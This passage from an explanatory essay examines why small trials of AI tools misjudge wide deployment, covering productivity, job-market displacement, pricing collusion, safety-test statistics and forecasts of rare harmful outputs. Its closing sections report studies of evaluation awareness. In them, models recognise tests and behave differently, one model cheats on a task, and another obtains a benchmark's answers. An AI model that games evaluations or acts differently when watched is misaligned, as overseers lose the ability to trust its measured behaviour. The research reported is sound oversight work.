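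AI's share of the doubling is uncertain too, because developers chose when to start using it. The researchers' main estimate, which removes changes that affected the whole company in the same month, is a 46% gain in output. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, put the average gain at 14% to 18%, and neither result is significant at the usual 5% level. The researchers think these methods understate a gain that grows with use. But they regard their results as an upper bound for other companies, because this one had many new projects and no limit on AI spending. The gain was 44% in newer code and 12%, which could be chance, in code from before 2022. The smaller gain in older code fits with the slowdown that METR measured among maintainers of large, mature projects.

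At this company, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than others by the same developer in the same month, after adjustment for size. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that pull requests from the agents it covers were merged faster on average than human ones, possibly because they were narrower in scope. Using AI will therefore not necessarily slow down review.

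### Earnings and hours in Denmark

If AI had already transformed what workers produce, some of the change might appear in their pay or hours. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) looked for such effects in Denmark. They surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations that AI chatbots can help with, such as accounting, teaching and software development, and linked the answers to official monthly records. They then compared how the earnings and hours of chatbot users and non-users had changed since ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

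By December 2024 there was no measurable difference, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 2%. The result was the same for daily users, people who reported large benefits, and workplaces that encouraged AI and paid for training. In an earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard estimated an average time saving of 3%, which would leave little room for higher pay.

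About 85% of users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks, and fewer than 10% took more breaks. AI also created work, such as checking its output or fitting it into existing routines. Even among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% reported extra work because of AI, largely from monitoring and responding to their students' use of it.

However, these records do not measure output. If an accountant handles 10% more clients in the same hours for the same salary, the records show no effect on earnings or hours. The researchers had company financial data only up to 2022, too early to show what employers gained. The records also end before the coding agents of 2025. For evidence on employers, Humlum and Vestergaard cite Yotzov and colleagues (2026), who found that many firms had adopted generative AI but saw limited effects on employment or revenue productivity. That evidence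 is closer to final output, but it consists of the firms' own perceptions.

### The argument that the gains will come later

Many economists argue that organisations need time to rearrange their work. In 1987 Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Later research found that investments in computers paid off when companies also changed their workflows, skills and decision-making. On this view, productivity can follow a "J-curve", stagnating or dipping while firms pay for training and new routines, then rising once these are in place.

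In the invented company with 100 developers, the reviewers could check only 1,100 changes a month. If 20 developers stopped writing code and each reviewed 25 changes a month, the company could check all 1,600 changes that the other 80 would propose. Its gain would rise from 10% to 60% with the same AI tool. In Eastwood's article *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Demirer recommends this kind of reorganization, including smaller teams and more people on the late stages of production.

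Developers at the company that He and colleagues studied produced about 12% more when they first adopted AI, 51% more after three months and 99% more after nine. This growth seems to support the argument, but the AI models also improved during the same months, and the researchers could not separate the two causes. When they tested for the effect of a new model in August 2025, a month without a release, they found an effect as large as those for the real releases.

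Demirer and colleagues favour the other explanation. Among the earliest users of Claude Code, an interactive agent, the gain levelled off after the first months and then rose sharply when Anthropic released a better model. Early users of autocomplete in 2022, whose model did not change, showed no such rise. This suggests that better models matter more than individual practice, but it does not test what happens when a whole company reorganises.

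The Danish results count somewhat against quick gains from AI, since even workplaces that had invested in it showed no effect on pay or employment. But two years may be too short, and the gains could go to owners or customers. Supporters of the argument can explain any disappointing result by saying it is too early, so they need to specify in advance what should improve and by when.

A company could test whether reorganisation releases the gains from AI by giving teams the same AI model and randomly choosing some of them to move staff from coding to review and release. Some teams without AI would need to make the same change, because more reviewers might help any team. This comparison may be difficult to arrange, since METR found that many developers now refuse to work without AI. If the argument is right, the teams with both AI and the new staffing should deliver more finished software that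 customers use, and their lead should grow while the model stays the same. If they are no further ahead by the agreed date, the delay in gains from AI probably has another cause. A cheaper first step would be for companies to link their coding records to outages, customer use and revenue.

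## Effects that appear when most people use the system

In the invented company with 100 developers, the pilot went well because the 90 developers without the AI tool left the reviewers with spare time. Job applicants similarly compete for a limited number of vacancies, shops for customers and drivers for road space, so a tool may help its first users mainly by putting them ahead of people who don't have it. That advantage shrinks as more people use the tool.

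### One more user and all users

Ordinary trials rely on the assumption that one person's treatment leaves everyone else's outcome unchanged. Statisticians include this in the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA). The assumption is reasonable for a headache tablet, which affects only the person who takes it, but it fails when a treatment has spillovers, or effects on other people.

Let Y(d, s) be a person's outcome, where d is 1 if that person has the tool and 0 if not, and s is the share of other people who have it. Two different effects follow:

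effect of treating one more person = Y(1, s) − Y(0, s)

effect of treating everyone = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0)

Y(t, s) is a person's outcome, where t is 1 if that person uses the tool and 0 if not, and s is the share of other people who use it. A small trial takes place while s is close to 0, so it estimates Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0). The effect of treating everyone is Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0). Without spillovers, s makes no difference and the two effects are equal. With spillovers, an analyst would have to add Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0) to the trial's estimate. This is the change in a user's outcome when everyone else adopts the tool too, and the trial has no data on it.

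Suppose 1,000 applicants compete for 500 jobs, so each has a 50% chance. Ten of them use an AI tool to write their applications, and employers hire seven of the ten. The other 990 applicants share the remaining 493 jobs. If a user's chance always stays about 1.4 times a non-user's, the results at wider use are:

| Applicants with the tool | Chance with it | Chance without it | Difference | Total hired |
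|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 50% | – | 500 |
| 10 | 70% | 49.8% | 20 points | 500 |
| 500 | 58% | 42% | 17 points | 500 |
| 990 | 50% | 36% | 14 points | 500 |
| 1,000 | 50% | – | – | 500 |

When all 1,000 applicants have the tool, their average gain is zero because there are still only 500 jobs. A larger trial would not reveal this, because one that gave the tool to half the applicants would still measure a benefit of 17 percentage points. Each applicant also has a good reason to buy the tool, since when all but ten have it, those ten each have only a 36% chance of getting a job. If the tool costs $20, the applicants together spend $20,000 without getting any more jobs.

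The example assumes that employers fill exactly 500 posts whatever happens. If better applications helped them fill posts they would otherwise have left empty, part of the gain would remain.

### The French job-placement experiment

*Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) measured how much of such a gain remains among French graduates looking for work. The figures here come from this working paper, which became a 2013 journal article of the same title. The graduates were under 30, and most had been out of work for at least six months. Private agencies gave each one weekly meetings with a personal adviser. The agencies received their full fee only if the client found a job with a contract of at least six months and was still in work six months later.

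The researchers first randomly assigned each of 235 local labour markets a share of eligible graduates who would be offered help: 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. They then randomly chose which graduates would get the offer. An ordinary trial has only the second step, so its comparison group competes with the people who are treated. In this study, the 0% areas also showed how graduates did when none of their rivals had the extra help.

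The table shows differences in percentage points eight months later, for graduates who did not already have a job at the start:

| Comparison | Fixed-term contract of six months or more | Any long-term job |
|---|---|---|
| Offered help, against others in the same areas | +2.3 | +2.5 |
| Not offered help, against graduates in areas without the programme | −1.3 | −2.1 |
| Offered help, against graduates in areas without the programme | +1.0 | +0.4 |

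A trial within the same areas would have appeared to show that the programme raised the share of graduates in long-term jobs by 2.5 points. Most of that apparent gain arose because graduates without an offer did worse than they would have without the programme. Only 43% of those with an offer took it up, and the rest seem to have lost ground along with the comparison group.

The evidence for displacement is weak in the full sample. The −1.3 could easily be due to chance, and the −2.1 is significant only at the 10% level. The losses also appeared among men but not clearly among women, which the researchers had not expected and could not explain. They did not find that losses grew with the share of graduates offered help. This is not very surprising, because eligible graduates were only 19% of young jobseekers, so raising the share from 25% to 75% changed the proportion of young competitors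 with an offer by less than ten points.

Displacement was much clearer where jobs were scarce. Crépon and colleagues found that in areas with high unemployment during the 2008 recession, people without help were 7.7 percentage points less likely to have a long-term job. They found no significant loss elsewhere. This fits their model, in which nobody loses out if employers create jobs as fast as people look for them. If equipment or managers are in short supply, extra effort by some jobseekers mostly changes who gets the existing jobs.

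The researchers also estimated that, for every 1,000 participants, 57 more had a long-term job compared with non-participants in the same areas, and 36 more compared with areas without the programme. But there were about 2,300 other eligible graduates for every 1,000 participants, and about 48 of them missed out on a job they would otherwise have found. The net effect is a loss of 12 jobs, although the margin of error includes zero and the figure leaves out any losses among older or less educated jobseekers. The participants' advantage had disappeared after 12 months.

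The evidence from other programmes is mixed. Crépon and colleagues cite a study of a British scheme for unemployed young people that found no significant harm to those outside it, and a Danish one that found hints of substantial harm. Planners therefore have to measure displacement in each market rather than subtract a standard amount.

### When everyone can write a good application

*Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023) describes a trial of writing help for jobseekers, which is close to the invented example. The trial included 480,948 people who joined an online job market in the summer of 2021. Half of them got software that corrected their spelling, grammar and style as they wrote their profiles. Those who got the software were 8% more likely to find work than those who didn't, with a confidence interval from 3%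 to 13%, and employers were just as satisfied with them afterwards.

The trial had nearly half a million participants, but it did not measure the effect of giving the software to everyone. The newcomers competed with established freelancers and with one another, so some of the extra jobs might otherwise have gone to other people. Van Inwegen and colleagues say they cannot measure this effect, though they expect it to be small. Their results suggest that corrections helped employers see what an applicant could do. If so, part of the benefit could remain if everyone used the software, because employers could still choose better.

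The 2021 software corrected what people had written, but language models write the whole application, which may remove information that employers relied on. Economists call an action a signal if others can infer from it something they cannot observe directly, usually because the action is easier for a capable person than for an incapable one. A proposal that addresses the details of a job advert takes effort to write, but less for a freelancer who knows the work.

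*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) measured this signal in observed behavior on Freelancer.com, a website where freelancers bid for small jobs with a price and a short written proposal. Before language models were widely used, a clearly better-tailored proposal (by one standard deviation) raised a programmer's chance of getting a job as much as cutting the price by $26. This was a large advantage, since most bids were between $30 and $250. Tailored proposals also predicted who would complete the job. After language models arrived, employers gave much less weight to tailoring, and it no longer predicted completion.

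To estimate the effect on hiring, Galdin and Silbert simulated the same market without any written signal. Employers in the simulation hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Able freelancers tended to have higher costs, so they lost out once applicants could compete only on price and visible record. Total hires per advert fell by just 1.5%. The simulation assumes that proposals have become useless and leaves out everything else that AI might change, such as how well people do the work.

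*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) examines what happened when the same website introduced a button that writes proposals. Only members on certain paid plans could use it, and it wrote about 17% of all proposals in the following months. Members sent more than three quarters of these to the employer within a minute.

Members with access to the button were about 5% more likely to hear back from an employer, but this estimate did not hold under reasonable changes to the assumptions. The effect on the market was clearer. The link between a tailored proposal and a reply from the employer weakened by 52% overall, by 70% for proposals written with the button, and by 36% for those written without it. Freelancers who still wrote each proposal by hand therefore also got less credit for the effort, a spillover that a comparison of users and non-users would miss. Some of the decline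 may be due to GPT-4, which OpenAI had released a month earlier, since freelancers could use it to write proposals without the button.

Employers gave more weight to freelancers' past reviews instead, and the link between reputation and replies became 22% stronger. The share of adverts that led to an interview, a hire or a finished job did not visibly change. This is compatible with the simulation, in which the total number of hires also hardly changed. However, Cui, Dias and Ye did not measure whether more able people lost out. They also point out that reviews are unusually easy to find on Freelancer.com. Someone applying for a first job or a university place has no such record, so losing the written signal could do more harm there.

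### Pricing software in competing firms

A shop that tests pricing software while its rivals set prices by hand learns how the software performs against people. Once the rivals have similar software, each program reacts to the others. The programs might undercut one another until the shop's gain is gone, or settle on higher prices, which would help the shops and harm their customers.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated the second outcome in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. They had simple learning programs repeatedly set prices against each other. The programs had no instructions to cooperate and no way to communicate, but they consistently learned to charge more than competing firms normally would. If one cut its price, the others cut theirs for a while and then gradually returned to the high level, which made undercutting unprofitable. The programs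 took hundreds of thousands of rounds in an artificial market to learn this, so the result may not hold for real shops.

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), Assad, Clark and colleagues found that profit margins at German petrol stations rose after the stations adopted pricing software, but only at those with competitors nearby. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted it. Testing the software at only one of the two would have shown no increase. The researchers had no list of adopters, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how a station set its prices and may have misclassified some stations.

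### Many decisions from one model

Wide use can also cause harm even when each user gets the result the trial predicted. Suppose a group of suitable applicants all apply to the same three employers. If the employers make separate judgments, they wrongly reject different people, but if they use the same screening model, all three reject the same suitable applicants.

| Screening method | Suitable applicants each employer turns down | Suitable applicants all three turn down |
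|---|---|---|
| Separate judgments, each wrong 20% of the time | 200 | 8 |
| One shared model, wrong 20% of the time | 200 | 200 |
| One shared model, wrong 10% of the time | 100 | 100 |

A trial at one employer would correctly show that the last model halves the number of mistakes, but across the three employers it raises the number of suitable people who get no offer from 8 to 100. These figures exaggerate the contrast because they treat the separate judgments as fully independent, and human recruiters share prejudices too.

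Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that, under certain conditions, two firms can make worse hires overall when both switch to the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than either firm's own judgment. The result is theoretical, and the paper doesn't estimate how often this happens.

Even if organisations buy AI systems from different suppliers, those systems may still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of several hundred models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. This does not show whether the models would turn away the same jobseekers.

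### When more users raise the benefit

Spillovers can also make a trial too pessimistic, a possibility that Al-Ubaydli and colleagues allow for in their theoretical model.

Deworming is the best-known observed case of such an effect. Infected children spread worms to others, so treating some pupils also protects their classmates. In *Worms* (2004), Miguel and Kremer studied a programme that treated whole schools in Kenya in a nearly random order. Infections also fell among untreated pupils in the treated schools. Later researchers found coding errors that weakened the evidence for benefits at schools several kilometres away, but not the evidence for benefits within treated schools.

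Suppose half the pupils in a school take the tablets, and infection falls from 50% to 20% among them and to 35% among the rest. A trial that compares the two groups will show a benefit of 15 percentage points, but the programme reduced infection among the treated pupils by 30 points. The trial understates the benefit because the programme also helped the comparison group, whereas in France the same kind of trial overstated it because the programme made the comparison group do worse.

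An AI tool can have the same advantage if its users supply information that helps others. A navigation app uses data from its users' phones to detect where traffic has stopped, and it can rarely do this with only ten users in a city. But drivers also act on the app's advice, which creates a different problem.

### Predictions that change the data

Some drivers who see a forecast of heavy traffic on a bridge take another route, so the delay is shorter than forecast. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2020) gives a general theory of predictions that affect what they predict. In these cases the model itself causes the data to change, unlike in an ordinary distribution shift.

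Let θ stand for a model's settings, and let D(θ) be the data that arise once people react to it. A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data it produces:

θ* = the θ with the lowest average error on data from D(θ*)

A developer who retrained a stable model on new data would get the same model back. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025), a survey of related research, roughly describes a stable model as one whose predictions fit the outcomes they cause instead of past data.

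Suppose the usual delay on the bridge is 40 minutes, and drivers with the app avoid the bridge more when it forecasts a longer delay:

actual delay = 40 − 0.5 × share of drivers with the app × forecast

In a pilot with 2% of drivers, the app forecasts 40 minutes and the delay is 39.6, so the forecast looks excellent. Then every driver gets the app, and the developer retrains it after each round on the latest delay:

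| | Forecast | Actual delay | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, 2% of drivers | 40 minutes | 39.6 minutes | 0.4 minutes |
| All drivers, round 1 | 40 minutes | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
| All drivers, round 2 | 20 minutes | 30 minutes | 10 minutes |

With further retraining, the forecast settles at about 26.7 minutes, where it matches the delay it produces (40 − 0.5 × 26.7 ≈ 26.7).

Retraining does not always lead to a stable forecast. If drivers reacted twice as strongly, the delay would be 40 minus the forecast. A forecast of 40 would keep drivers off the bridge and cut the delay to 0. The retrained app would then forecast 0, drivers would return, and the delay would rise to 40. The app would alternate between these two forecasts forever, even though a forecast of 20 would be stable. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining reaches a stable point if the data react weakly enough to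 the model and the measure of error is well behaved.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's review, *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), describes later versions of the theory that cover several competing models, users who lose trust after bad predictions, and generative models that learn from their own output. In the last case, retraining stabilizes if that output is a small enough part of the new training data. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the guarantee to many ordinary algorithms that learn from their whole history. In the bridge example with the stronger reaction, an app that forecast the average of all past delays would have one bad round and then forecast 20 minutes, the average of 40 and 0.

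A stable forecast is accurate, but it need not give the best result for the city. If the app forecast 40 minutes every day, the delay in the first example would stay at 20 minutes instead of 26.7, at least until drivers stopped believing the forecast. Accuracy also doesn't determine whether the city should have the app at all. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that the original theory compares models only with one another, not with having no model, so it cannot define the effect of deploying one. On the bridge, deploying the app reduces the delay by 20 minutes in the first round, 10 in the second and about 13 in the long run. A full account would subtract any delay that diverted drivers add on other roads.

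### Adaptation by users

People also change how they use a system as they get used to it. A novelty effect is an early response that fades once the system is no longer new. Suppose a tool permanently saves two minutes a day, and enthusiasm adds another six minutes a day in the first week, three in the second, and half as much each week after that. A two-week test would measure an average saving of 6.5 minutes a day, but the average over a year would be about 2.2. A short test can also underestimate the benefit, because users who need practice may gain little in the first weeks and more later.

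Google measured slower learning of this kind in its advertising. In *Focusing on the Long-term*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) showed groups of users different amounts and qualities of advertising for months, then showed everyone the same advertisements. Users who had previously seen worse advertisements clicked less often, because they had learned to ignore advertising. A short A/B test would have measured the extra revenue from more advertisements but not the later loss. Based on these findings, Google halved the number of advertisements in its mobile search results.

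Some users adapt by gaming the system, which means improving what it measures without improving what the measure stands for. If a bank's software favours loan applicants who keep a certain balance, people can borrow from relatives for a week to reach it. Few would do this during a pilot at one branch, because few would know the rule and learning it would bring little benefit. When every branch uses the software, more people know the rule and it is more useful to learn. Cui, Dias and Ye cite a theoretical analysis by Frankel and Kartik (2019) of how gaming can make the information in a market worse.

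A slower form of adaptation is the loss of skills that people no longer practise. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for it in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a study of four centres in Poland. A colonoscopy is an examination of the bowel with a camera, and doctors use it to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen, but the doctors continued to do some examinations without it. The researchers compared the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma in the three months before and after the change:

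| | Examinations | Adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

The rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each, so the researchers suggest that regular use of AI had made them less attentive when they worked without it.

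The study's design cannot establish that using AI weakened the doctors' skill, because the researchers did not randomly assign patients to examinations with or without AI. The patients examined without AI before and after its introduction may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. The doctors were also busier. Examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382 over the same length of time, and hurried doctors may miss more. Even with AI, the detection rate was 25.3%, below the old rate without it. If the AI helped at all, something other than lost skill, such as workload or healthier patients, may have lowered detection both with and without AI. Three months is a short time for an experienced doctor to lose a skill, though it may be long enough to form a habit of waiting for the software.

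If the loss is real, earlier trials of such software may have overstated its benefit. The researchers note that doctors in the comparison groups of those trials may have been using AI for their other patients. Suppose a doctor finds adenomas in 28% of patients before ever using AI, in 30% with AI, and in only 22% without it after getting used to it. A trial with such doctors would show a benefit of 8 percentage points, although their detection rate with AI is only 2 points higher than it was before the hospital bought the software. When the software is out of order, their rate is 6 points lower than it was originally.

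## Rare failures and behaviour that safety tests miss

Wide use can also expose faults that a system had from the start. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to one request in 10,000, a test of 3,000 requests has about a 74% chance of missing the problem. At 10 million requests a day, it will give about 1,000 dangerous answers daily.

### What a test without failures can show

Let p be the chance that a request leads to a failure, and suppose the tests are independent, so that one result gives no hint about the next. The chance that all n tests pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher p is, the less likely a clean result becomes. The usual upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

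(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last line works because ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p when p is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three: after n independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. For a product with 10 million uses a day, it gives:

| Tests, all passed | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate |
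|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

A developer who finds no failure in 3,000 tests therefore cannot rule out 10,000 failures a day, though the true rate may be far lower or zero.

The same arithmetic applies to self-driving cars. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of RAND calculated that such cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers in the US, whose rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. That would take 100 cars more than 12 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Showing that the cars are safer takes fewer miles when the events being counted are more common. By January 2025 Waymo's driverless taxis had covered 56.7 million miles, and the company's researchers estimated that they had 85% fewer crashes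 with suspected serious injuries than human drivers would have had. But this was only about a fifth of the mileage needed for a claim about deaths, and some of it was driven with older software.

### When the bound is too low

The rule of three counts independent tests, but test questions often come in families. Suppose the 3,000 tests consist of 100 questions in 30 versions each. If all versions of a question pass or fail together, the developer has really run 100 tests, and the bound is 3% instead of 0.1%. For partial correlation, a standard approximation is:

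effective number of tests = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of versions per question, and ρ is the correlation between their results. With m = 30 and ρ = 0.5, the 3,000 tests give about as much information as 194 independent tests, and the bound is about 1.5%.

The rule also applies only to the mix of requests in the test. Suppose 1% of real requests are of a kind that the test leaves out, and 5% of those fail. The product will then fail 5,000 times a day on these requests alone, and three million more tests of the old kind would reveal none of these failures. Long conversations are a likely example. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that Anthropic warned in a November 2026 paper that single-prompt tests may not reveal how models behave in real situations. A model may answer the first message properly but give harmful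 information after the user has gradually changed the context.

Models usually fail more often on deliberately difficult requests than in ordinary use, so tests made up of such requests tend to overstate the everyday failure rate. It is still reassuring when a model gets through one of these tests without failing.

### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a harmful request once may comply the next time. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to five small, openly available models. They first took one answer to each request, with the model always choosing the most probable next word. Then they let the models choose at random and collected 10,000 answers to each request. The table shows the share of requests that led to at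 least one harmful answer:

| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another AI model judged which answers were harmful, and with so many answers, even rare mistakes could distort the results. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to have produced a harmful answer even if none had. Olmo's rate of 17.9% suggests the judge made such mistakes far less often, at least on Olmo's answers.

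Small changes in wording mattered too. Angell and colleagues had an AI model reword each request 25 times without trying to trick the models being tested. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer was below one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. The 19% may be too high because it is the largest of 25 estimates. But harmful answers did appear sooner when the researchers sampled answers to the riskiest rewordings directly.

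### Forecasting the worst queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a method for using these small probabilities to estimate risks that have not yet appeared in a test. It starts with each query's elicitation probability, p, the chance that the query produces the bad behaviour. Even if all 1,000 test queries got safe answers, some were more likely to produce the behaviour than others. The method uses the pattern among the highest values of p to forecast the highest value among 100,000 queries.

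The researchers first convert each probability to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

A higher score means a higher risk. They then take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a straight line to them:

ln(share of queries with a score above ψ) = aψ + b

The value of a is negative because fewer queries have very high scores. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics about the largest values in a sample. The theory shows that the upper tails of many distributions take one of a few shapes. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution.

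In a deployment with n queries, about one query should belong to the riskiest 1/n. Setting the share to 1/n gives that query's score, Q(n), which the last formula turns back into a probability:

Q(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

forecast probability = exp(−exp(−Q(n)))

The paper prints the first formula with a minus sign before b, which contradicts its own preceding line.

Suppose a test of 1,000 queries finds that the riskiest one in 100 has at least a 0.01% chance of a bad output, and the riskiest one in 1,000 has at least a 0.1% chance. For simplicity, the line here goes through these two points instead of ten. As powers of ten, the probabilities are 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, so the exponent shrank by a quarter when the number of queries grew tenfold. On the straight line, it shrinks by a quarter at every further step:

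| Riskiest query in | Exponent | Chance of a bad output |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | −4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (measured) | −3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −2.25 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.69 | 2.1% |

The forecast is based on a few queries, so a small change in one measurement can change it a lot. If the second measurement had been 0.05% instead of 0.1%, the forecast for 100,000 queries would have been 0.56% instead of 2.1%.

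The same line gives the share of queries above any chosen level of risk and the chance that a deployment produces at least one bad output. That chance can be high even if no single query is very risky. If 10,000 queries each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of a bad output, the chance of at least one is about 63%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had an AI model write 100,000 queries about each substance and used small samples to forecast the results for larger ones. For comparison, they used a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores, not just the highest. The table converts the average errors, which the paper gives on a logarithmic scale, into multiples of the true value:

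| Forecast | Error of the tail method | Error of the simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a bad output from the riskiest query | about 50-fold | about 250-fold |
| Share of queries above a set level of risk | 6- to 7-fold | 2,000- to 11,000-fold |
| Chance of at least one bad output | about 20-fold | about 300-fold |

For the riskiest query, 72% of the tail method's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. If that share and the 50-fold average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Most of the true probabilities were tiny, so even these misses were small in percentage points. Underestimating the risk could lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The tail method underestimated it in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

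Most of these tests measured the chance of one specific harmful sentence, which takes much less computation than measuring the chance of any harmful answer. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those with a telltale keyword. The forecast for the riskiest query was off by 17 percentage points on average, and it was correct in three cases out of four about whether the risk would exceed 50%.

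The main assumption is that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens if they differ, and they acknowledge that attackers may adapt to a model and that people may find new uses for it. Their largest simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times the size of the test. A developer who wants to forecast a billion queries from 1,000 has to trust the line at a million times the size of the test, which is 1,000 times larger than the biggest increase they simulated.

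Angell and colleagues estimated the probabilities with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeated questioning needs. They sampled answers from an altered version of the model that misbehaves more often, then weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. This method requires access to the model's internals. Estimates from 30% of their reworded requests also predicted the highest risks among the other 70% well. But the researchers seem to have split the rewordings at random, so most requests probably had versions in both parts. Real users' new requests would be less similar to the old ones.

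### Models that recognise a test

Forecasts from test queries also fail if the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. This recognition, shown in the model's reasoning or behaviour, is called evaluation awareness. A model may behave well because it expects to be graded, or badly because it infers that its actions in a simulation have no real consequences.

The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to ask models whether a transcript comes from a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) did this in *EvalDetectBench*, showing 12 models a set of 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The models' scores, measured as area under the curve (0.5 means guessing and 1 means a perfect ranking), ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 at the top. In each of the three commercial model families, the newest model scored highest.

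These scores depend on the transcripts and questions used. Models rated real conversations with Claude as less test-like than those with other companies' models, so the choice of transcripts could change the ranking. The best questions for one model were sometimes nearly useless for another. A model may also recognise a test when asked but never think about it otherwise, so Li and colleagues regard their scores as an upper bound on spontaneous awareness. The bound holds only if the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested.

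Researchers can also read a model's written reasoning and measure how often it mentions being tested. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that this rate rose from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate is a lower bound on how often a model recognises a test, because it may do so without writing it down.

Researchers can train a simple classifier on a model's internal signals to distinguish test prompts from real ones. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that this worked to some degree in all six models it covers, with an area under the curve above 0.7. But test questions often look different from ordinary requests, so a classifier may be detecting the format of an exam question rather than any belief the model has about its situation.

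### How awareness changes behaviour

Evidence is mixed on how models' awareness of being tested affects their behaviour. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a joint post from Apollo Research and OpenAI, reports that this awareness has already influenced tests of alignment, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues (2026) in which models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour.

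Awareness of being tested can even make a model look worse than it is. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Hsu and Arnesen that compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations during real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. References to being tested appeared in their reasoning in 57% to 84% of test cases, compared with 5% to 24% of cases in real use.

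The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to have mattered more than knowing they were being tested. Models succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 23% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they took the warning for a trick. The study matched tests with real cases only approximately, so some of the gap may come from differences between the tasks.

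*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured the effect of telling a model that it is in a test, by adding a sentence to a task saying that it was part of a benchmark. The sentence reduced Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% of attempts to 7%, but barely changed the rate for the older Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The test used one artificial task, and peralice calls the results very tentative. Being told about a test may also affect a model differently from working it out.

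A model's awareness that it is being tested can also distort measurements of its ability. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model recognised a web-search benchmark and obtained the benchmark's answers, which casts doubt on the scores.

### Evaluation awareness in recent system cards

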